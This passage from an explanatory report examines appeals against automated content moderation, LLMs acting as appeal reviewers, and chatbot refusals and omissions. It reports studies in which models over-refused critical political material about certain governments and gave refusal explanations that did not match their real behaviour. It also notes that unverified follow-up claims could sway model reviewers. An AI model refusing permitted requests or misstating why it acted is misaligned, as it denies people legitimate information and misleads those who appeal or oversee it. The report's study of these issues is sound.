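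Researchers can at least check whether a platform's numbers are consistent. Trujillo and colleagues compared platforms' reports for late 2025 with the EU's public database of statements of reasons. Facebook's two counts of actions taken on its own initiative were within about 7% of each other. TikTok reported 259 million such actions but filed only 169 million statements, and YouTube reported 30 million for user content but filed only 170,000 statements. The causes are unknown, and the discrepancies don't show that any content was wrongly removed. But when a platform's two counts differ by a factor of more than 100, as YouTube's do, there is some reason to doubt the error rate it reports per removal.

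The database doesn't contain the removed posts, so nobody can use it to judge whether a removal was justified. Singh and colleagues could reassess moderation decisions on Bluesky only because it publishes its moderation log and leaves most labelled posts available. The researchers made these assessments themselves, and other people might have judged some posts differently.

On the larger platforms, the best audit would probably combine the two methods. An independent body would draw the sample, the platform would provide the posts, and reviewers who know journalism or medicine would judge them. The reviewers could also record removals that correctly applied a bad rule, which a precision figure does not measure. Davy hopes that the act's provision giving approved researchers access to platform data will make such figures possible.

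Davy notes that in 2019, independent experts commissioned by Facebook asked the company to publish precision and recall, and warned against using appeal reversals as the only public measure of accuracy. Meta published its first worldwide precision figures in December 2025.

### Meta's January 2025 change

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would narrow its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender, stop using software to look for less serious violations, and require more confidence before removing a post. It justified the change partly by its estimate that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes in December 2024, when it was removing millions of items a day. That implies a precision of 80% to 90%.

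Meta reported that mistakes in the United States fell by half in early 2025, but precision seems to have improved much less. Meta put it at just over 87% on Instagram in the third quarter, still within the range it had estimated for December 2024. The mid-2026 figures of 91% and 92% are only slightly above the top of that range.

The number of mistakes can fall much faster than the share of removals that are wrong. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and gets 15% of them wrong, then cuts its removals to 600,000 and gets 12.5% wrong. Its mistakes fall by half, from 150,000 to 75,000, but the share of removals that are wrong falls by only a sixth. These numbers are invented, and Meta's estimate for 2024 was rough. Users benefit from fewer mistakes, but when Meta removes a newspaper's post today, the chance that the removal is a mistake under Meta's own rules is only slightly lower than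 before.

Harmful content doesn't seem to have surged. In the third quarter of 2025, the prevalence of nudity and violent content rose on both platforms, as did bullying on Facebook. Meta attributed this largely to new training that changed how reviewers labelled the samples. Violent content on Facebook then fell from about 0.2% of views to about 0.15% in the fourth quarter, after Meta adjusted its detection software. Nudity on Facebook fell from about 0.1% to 0.07% or 0.08% by the second quarter of 2026, a drop Meta credits to language models.

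These figures are weaker evidence than they look. When Meta narrows a rule, posts that used to count as violations become permitted, so prevalence can stay level while more people see those posts. In March 2026 Meta also announced that it was using AI to help estimate prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. If the model that measures violations and the model that removes them misclassify the same posts, the error won't appear in the published figures.

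Accurate journalism and health information may have gained less from the change than ordinary political argument did. Meta kept using software to search for the violations it considers most serious, including those involving terrorism and drugs. Accurate reporting and medical advice on these subjects can closely resemble violations. The software flagged the eating disorder recovery story in March 2025, two months after the announcement, and the video about pregnancy medicines in 2026.

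## What an appeal needs when an AI system controls access to information

Most appeal procedures are designed for a person to hear the complaint. A language model can now remove a post, explain the removal and judge the complaint, and a chatbot can keep an article from readers without removing it. The failures in earlier cases suggest six requirements for an appeal to work under these conditions.

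### Six requirements

An appeal has to start from a reason that is specific and true. Meta told Jasmine Ault only that her account didn't follow its rules, which gave her nothing specific to contest. No Kings got a more detailed explanation, but it changed the next day. *The Santa Clara Principles*, standards that human rights groups first published in 2018 and later expanded, ask companies to identify the content, cite the exact clause and disclose how they detected the violation. Users should be able to open the notice even after losing their accounts. If a language model made the decision, the notice should draw on a record made at the time, including the model's version and the passage it relied on. A platform can test the stated reason by deleting that passage and running the post through the model again. If the model still removes the post, something else must have contributed to the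 decision.

The reviewer must be able to disagree with the first decision. In the Somaliland case, Meta assigned a moderator an appeal against that moderator's own ruling. The principles call for a person or panel who took no part in the first decision and who knows the language and culture involved. An independent reviewer wouldn't have been enough to get the Hyderabad newspaper's report on the Taliban restored, because the second reviewer had to follow the same flawed guidance as the first. Reviewers also need a way to report that a rule is producing bad results, and someone must be responsible for responding to those reports.

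Users need to be able to supply context, and the reviewer has to see it. One Instagram reviewer saw only one picture from a set about eating disorders and misread it. In recommendations published in July 2026, EFF asks platforms to let users explain the context of a removed post and to have human moderators decide appeals promptly. A useful form would accept a link and a short explanation, and would show the reviewer the whole post by default, since the user can't know which part the first reviewer missed.

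The time limit should suit the material. A week is far too long for a news report, which loses most of its audience within a day or two, but may be tolerable for a general guide to symptoms. The Santa Clara Principles suggest faster appeals for time-sensitive posts, such as political content during an election, and for people who may be targets of abusive takedown schemes. If the limit passes without a review, the better default for an account with a long clean record is to restore the material, unless the alleged violation is as serious as a credible threat. Meta's system instead closed the Somaliland page's appeal unread and left the page down.

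A successful appeal should also lead the platform to fix what caused the removal. Meta granted 210 appeals over the Colombian police cartoon but left the picture in its matching bank. With an LLM reviewer, the fault may lie in the written instructions. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how language models moderate reclaimed slurs, points out that no written policy can anticipate every case, so the model has to settle the ambiguity itself. Adding a sentence to the instructions is much quicker than retraining a classifier, but it can change decisions about unrelated posts. A platform should therefore run the same set of old cases before and after each edit.

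Finally, outsiders need a record they can check. Meta still hasn't published the audit of automated removals that the Oversight Board asked for in 2021. The Santa Clara Principles call for success rates on appeals against automated flags and for accuracy figures by language and type of content. The record should also show which model made each decision and whether a person reviewed it. Otherwise, nobody can reproduce a contested decision once the platform replaces the model. Removed posts can contain private information, so it makes sense to give auditors access to them without publishing them.

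### Can one AI system hear an appeal from another?

Human reviewers are often rushed or tired, as Meta said of some in the Somaliland case. A language model doesn't get tired, and it can process every picture in a set, the linked article and all the exceptions to a rule within seconds. This makes Meta's claim that its models make 13% fewer errors than its reviewers plausible, though the company hasn't published the test.

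Independent evidence shows that models can apply clear, narrow criteria very well. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study of when chatbots refuse requests, used a language model to sort 13,524 answers into refusals and compliance, with separate criteria for each of seven types of request. On a sample of 390 answers, the model agreed with careful human reviewers 97% of the time. But the reviewers also agreed with each other almost perfectly, so the task was easy. It is harder to judge whether a caption reports on an armed group or praises it.

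Language models do worse on disputed decisions. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 communities on Reddit, a discussion site where volunteers do most of the moderating. About one in seven actions came from a case where moderators had disagreed. The researchers then gave language models 24,000 of these cases, half of them disputed. The models matched the moderators' final decision less often in the disputed cases, where they were more consistent on removals than on approvals.

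Both results are discouraging for appeals, because every appeal involves a dispute and restoring a wrongly removed report requires an approval. But the results are less conclusive than they seem, because the study treated the last moderator's decision as correct, and some disputed cases may have no clear answer. People would struggle with those cases too. Most of the communities were also political or controversial, and all the decisions were made before December 2022.

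A more general problem is that two models can make the same mistakes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that users appeal against 1,000 removals, of which 100 were mistakes. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated to the first model's, will correct about 90 of them. A second model could also be right about 90% of posts in general but correct only 20 of the mistakes, because it learned from similar data or follows the same instructions as the first. A tired person who is less accurate on ordinary posts might still correct 60. Judging an appeals reviewer therefore requires knowing how often it is right about posts that the first system got wrong, and Meta's 13% figure doesn't show this.

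Platforms can try to make the second opinion more independent. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes systems in which one model argues for removal, another defends the post and a third decides. It cites research showing that such debates improve decisions on ambiguous content. But if all three are copies of one model, the defender may lack the fact that would save the post, for example that the Oromo Liberation Front is now a legal party. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) objects more broadly that AI "can only look backward", while appeals and deliberation help people apply rules to new situations. Letting the model search for current information would help with recent facts, but it wouldn't settle how a rule should treat an event that nobody foresaw.

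Letting users add context may also make an AI reviewer easier to mislead. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Follow-Up Effect*, tested models on simulated refund, insurance and similar requests that clearly failed the written criteria. An unverified claim often persuaded a model more when it arrived as a separate message than when it was part of the original request. One frontier model did not make this mistake. The experiment didn't cover moderation, but an appeal is also a follow-up message and often contains claims that the reviewer can't easily verify. Telling the models to treat everything the customer wrote as unverified reduced the errors in most cases, but it also made one model reject more requests that the records supported. A newsroom that truthfully explained its post could lose its appeal in the same way.

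An LLM reviewer's written explanation may not give the real cause of its decision either. In the Oversight Board's study, Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write a protest flyer about Turkey's president, saying it couldn't do so for any political figure "regardless of country". But it wrote the flyer every time the request was about Donald Trump or King Charles. Someone who saw only the refusal would have had no reason to doubt the explanation. In an appeal, such an explanation could lead a publisher to argue about a rule that played no part in the removal.

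Having a person confirm the model's decision may not be enough of a safeguard, because people tend to defer to software. In *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the legal scholars Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman cite research on this "automation bias" and warn that giving moderators more work will lead them to rubber-stamp more automated decisions. Reddit's moderators do overrule bots. Alipour and colleagues found that in disputes that began with a bot and ended with a person, a human approval directly followed the bot's removal 93% of the time. But they counted only cases in which moderators disagreed, so the figure doesn't show how many of the bots' mistakes people let stand. Moderators may also find it harder to overrule a language model that argues fluently for its decision than a crude word filter.

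A platform could measure how much reviewers defer to the model by planting some wrong recommendations among the real ones. If reviewers overruled only 30 of 100 planted mistakes, their confirmation would be worth little. The platform could also hide the model's recommendation until the reviewer has formed a first opinion. Both measures would slow the work slightly but would probably do more for users than a promise that a human is involved.

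Griffin and Stallman also doubt that EU law requires a person to review each complaint. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires staff supervision, but the act's preamble refers to human review of complaint "systems" rather than of individual complaints. Under their interpretation, a model could handle most complaints while staff checked samples. They would still let almost anyone who had lost a whole account appeal to a person. Their reading fits the wording, but a court could interpret the article more strictly.

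A sensible compromise is to let a model grant an appeal but not refuse one. If the model wrongly restores a post, the platform can remove it again, whereas a wrongful refusal may end the user's chance of getting the post restored. Posts that could cause serious harm within hours would need an exception. In the EU, staff would also have to supervise the appeals the model granted.

### Who gets a person's time

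Human review costs less than its critics sometimes imply, at least for posts. Suppose that a platform removes 1,000,000 posts a day and users appeal 3% of the removals. At four minutes each, the 30,000 appeals take 2,000 hours, or about 333 people working six hours a day on reviews. Covering weekends with a five-day week raises this to about 467. If a model granted a quarter of the appeals by itself, the daily number would fall from 333 to 250. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

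Appeals over comments would need many more reviewers. According to the Verfassungsblog article, YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months. If users appealed 3% of the comment removals and each appeal took four minutes, YouTube would need about 4,300 reviewers working each day. Few people would miss a human hearing as much for a deleted comment as for a deleted channel, so it is reasonable to give comments a procedure that takes less staff time.

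Now suppose the platform has only 100 reviewers, who can review 9,000 of the 30,000 appeals. Of all the appeals, 9,000 are justified. News and health posts account for 3,000 appeals, and half of these are justified. Listed newsrooms and health bodies filed 600 of those 3,000, and 400 of the 600 are justified. The platform could choose which appeals to review in several ways.

| Who gets reviewed first | Mistakes corrected | News and health mistakes corrected |
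|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2,700 | 450 |
| Listed sources, then random | 2,857 | 714 |
| News and health posts, then random | 3,167 | 1,500 |
| Posts the model is least sure about | 4,500 | 300 |
| News and health posts, then the model's doubtful cases | 4,500 | 1,500 |

The table assumes that reviewers always decide correctly and that half of the model's 9,000 least certain decisions were wrong. It also assumes that only 300 of the model's 1,500 mistakes about news and health are among those 9,000, because the model made most of these mistakes with high confidence. It could easily make such confident mistakes with reports that name a banned group or medical guides that give doses.

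Choosing which appeals to review by their source takes little staff time. Reviewing all 600 appeals from listed sources takes 40 hours, which is work for fewer than seven people. But like other protections based on status, this method leaves out freelancers and small clinics. Choosing by the model's uncertainty corrects the most mistakes overall, but it does worse for news and health than picking appeals at random.

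Putting publicly important posts first works best here, but this generously assumes that the platform can identify them. If a model does the sorting, it may miss the same reports it misclassified in the first place. Users could tick a box marked "news" or "health", but spammers would soon tick it too, so the platform would have to check a sample of the claims and ignore the box for accounts that misuse it. The last row matches the best overall total only because of the numbers chosen, but news and health appeals are generally a small part of the total, so reviewing them first delays the others only slightly.

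### Individual appeals, audits or a choice of filters

Advocates of individual due process believe that someone wrongly accused deserves an answer, however accurate the platform is on average. In 2020, EFF argued that platforms' pandemic automation should be temporary. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), EFF accepts that it has become permanent and acknowledges that it can spare moderators from viewing horrific material for low pay. EFF concludes that software should assist human moderators without replacing them, and that people should decide appeals.

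Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar at Stanford, thinks this puts the effort in the wrong place. In *Governing Online Speech* (2021), Douek described how platforms had moved from judging posts one at a time towards balancing interests across a whole system. At that scale they can't avoid errors, so they have to choose which kinds to risk. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), Douek argued that ever more individual review produces "accountability theatre". Douek thinks regulators should oversee the decisions that matter most, which a company makes earlier, when it sets thresholds, writes instructions and decides how many Urdu speakers to hire.

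Several failures support her view. Eight reviews of the Somaliland posts corrected nothing. According to EFF, leaked documents showed that Meta's software for detecting terrorist content had wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. Individual appeals would not fix a system like that, especially since many of the people affected would never appeal. An audit would also need fewer staff. On the invented platform, rechecking 1,000 random removals a day for ten minutes each would take about 28 people, compared with 333 for the appeals.

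But appeals succeed too often to be called "theatre". In the second half of 2025, the largest platforms in the EU fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of the 45.3 million decisions for which they disclosed the outcome of a complaint, according to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. The total includes product listings on shopping sites, but most of the complaints concerned social media. An audit that samples one removal in 1,000 would have left nearly all of those users without a remedy. Appeals can also reveal faults that an audit would miss. For the Colombian cartoon, 98% of appeals succeeded, which was strong evidence that it should not have been in the bank. A random sample of removals might have contained no copies of it.

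The two camps' positions are closer than their slogans. EFF wants regular audits, and the Santa Clara Principles call for detailed error data. Griffin and Stallman, who share much of Douek's scepticism, want a human hearing for people who lose their accounts. The camps mainly disagree about whether a reviewer's next hour should go to audits or individual appeals. An audit is probably the better use of that hour if the appeal is about a deleted comment, but an appeal over a lost page or a report on tomorrow's election should come first, because a better removal threshold next month won't repair the harm.

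Appeals also attract people who want to waste a platform's resources. While the EU was still negotiating the act, *The DSA's Industrial Model for Content Moderation* (Keller, 2022) warned that spammers and trolls could use groundless appeals to impose costs on platforms or push them into changing their rules. If a program files 100,000 appeals against the invented platform, reading them takes 6,667 hours, more than three days' work for all 333 reviewers. Propagandists can also use each specific reason a platform gives for a decision to learn how to word their next post.

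The Santa Clara Principles let companies withhold notices for spam, phishing and malware, provided they publish the exception. This makes sense for a scammer with 10,000 new accounts, but it could also deny a notice to a newsroom whose links a filter has mislabelled, as could the EU's exception for spam. Limiting the exception to accounts and websites without an established record would prevent most of that harm, though hijacked accounts would remain a problem.

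Platforms in the EU can suspend people who keep filing unfounded complaints about moderation decisions or unfounded reports against other people's posts. YouTube often suspends people for such complaints. In the second half of 2025, the largest platforms imposed about 1.65 million suspensions for unfounded complaints but only 438 for unfounded reports. The second figure looks low because organised groups use false reports to get journalists removed, though platforms may also receive fewer baseless reports than baseless complaints. A fair system would penalise both kinds of abuse and wouldn't count an honest appeal as abuse merely because it failed.

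Keller is also sceptical of relying on appeals to improve moderation, because the people who appeal tend to be more privileged. She suggests reviewing random samples of removals or letting expert groups challenge them. Her larger worry is that expensive procedures will drive out smaller platforms, leaving users with a few giants that moderate in much the same way. She would rather preserve different models, such as Reddit's volunteer moderators and Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, so that users who dislike one set of rules can choose another.

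Letting readers choose among filters suits matters of taste, such as how much swearing to allow, but does less for accurate information. If the default filter hides a clinic's page, the clinic doesn't regain the readers who keep that filter, and most people probably will. Readers who distrust vaccines could choose a filter that hides sound medical advice, and the clinic would have no mistake to appeal. Choice also can't correct a false accusation that a website is dangerous. It is most useful as a backup, since a newsroom that loses its page on one service can still reach readers on another.

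### When nothing has been removed

People increasingly get news and medical information from chatbots and AI search, which write an answer from several sources instead of listing links. These systems can refuse to discuss abortion pills, or answer a question about them without mentioning the best guide. The reader never sees the guide, but because it is still online, nobody sends a removal notice, and it isn't clear who would be entitled to complain.

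The Oversight Board's July 2026 study is the most detailed recent evidence on refusals. In March 2026 the Board gave the same seven kinds of request to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, making each request five times. Two kinds asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three asked for a yes-or-no opinion about a leader or government, and two asked for text that justified violence or joked about it. The requests covered four targets in each of ten places: a public office, a named person, an institution and the government as a whole. Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

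| Request | Refused, places without enforced restrictions | Refused, places with enforced restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flyer or limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Opinion on a leader or government | 41% | 41% |
| Text justifying or satirising violence | 94% | 92% |

The models were more than twice as likely to refuse critical material about the restrictive governments, although the requests came from Australia, where such criticism is legal. Individual models differed greatly. Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% for the freer places and 59% for the restrictive ones. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 0% and 30%. (A table in the study gives rates for the Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI models that conflict with its text, apparently because some rows carry the wrong model's name.)

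The study can't establish why this happens. Some refusals cited laws against insulting a monarch, but the reason given in a refusal is weak evidence of its cause. Local law can't be the whole explanation, because Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate despite its free speech protections. The models may have learned a general caution about sensitive places from their training data, or their developers may have trained it into them.

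The Board's tests had other limits. They used only English and covered only ten places, and companies have since released newer models. The Board tested the underlying models with some safety filters switched off, so users of the companies' own chatbots may get different answers. It also asked for political persuasion, whereas a reader looking for journalism or medical advice wants information. A model that won't write a protest flyer about Saudi Arabia might still summarise an accurate report on the country's prisons. When the Associated Press asked several AI companies about the findings, none replied immediately, according to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*.

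Omissions are harder to detect than refusals. A person who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, but someone who gets a confident answer based on three weak sources has no reason to suspect that better sources exist. Leaving out a particular source isn't necessarily an error, since an answer with room for five links must leave out thousands of pages, and the publisher may have blocked the company's software from reading its site. The problem is a pattern of omissions, such as when a system repeatedly answers drug safety questions without using any medical journal or health agency.

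Outside researchers can look for such patterns. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* presents AI Watchman, a public system that already tracks refusals on more than 400 social issues. A similar system for omissions would ask the same health and news questions every week and record which sources the answers used. It would cost more than counting refusals because experts would have to judge whether a missing source mattered. But a sudden disappearance, such as a health agency dropping out of every answer, would be easy to spot.

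The law offers little help so far. The EU's rules on statements of reasons and internal complaints protect users whose content a platform has restricted. They probably don't cover a reader whose question a chatbot refuses to answer, because none of the reader's content has been restricted, or a publisher left out of an answer, who may not be a user of the chatbot. Accountability is limited even for ordinary search. Google Search reported 17.8 million internal complaints in the second half of 2025 but, according to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, disclosed no outcomes.

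In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, sought comments in July 2026 on a proposed policy statement about language models. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) explains that the FTC is concerned about companies training models to "surreptitiously" distort answers to factual questions for ideological reasons. Calvert calls that premise speculative and contrasts it with the problem that the Oversight Board documented. The FTC's concern doesn't cover open refusals, which aren't surreptitious, or accidental omissions, which aren't ideological. Even if the FTC adopts the statement, an enforcement policy wouldn't by itself give a publisher a right to have an answer corrected.

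The Board recommends that AI companies tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has led to a refusal, and which restriction applies. This would give users the specific reason they need for an appeal, but only if the company can establish the real cause. To address omissions, companies could let publishers report answers that rely on wrong or outdated sources, and set a deadline for replying to them. A right to appear in answers would go too far, because spammers would claim it along with medical journals.

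Until such a route exists, a publisher's best option is to collect evidence for the company, a regulator or the press. It should save the exact question, the full answer, the date and the model's name, and repeat the question several times in new conversations. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a critical flyer about Japan's prime minister in three of five attempts, so a single refusal is weak evidence. Asking the same question about a comparable subject can also show whether the model applies its stated policy consistently.
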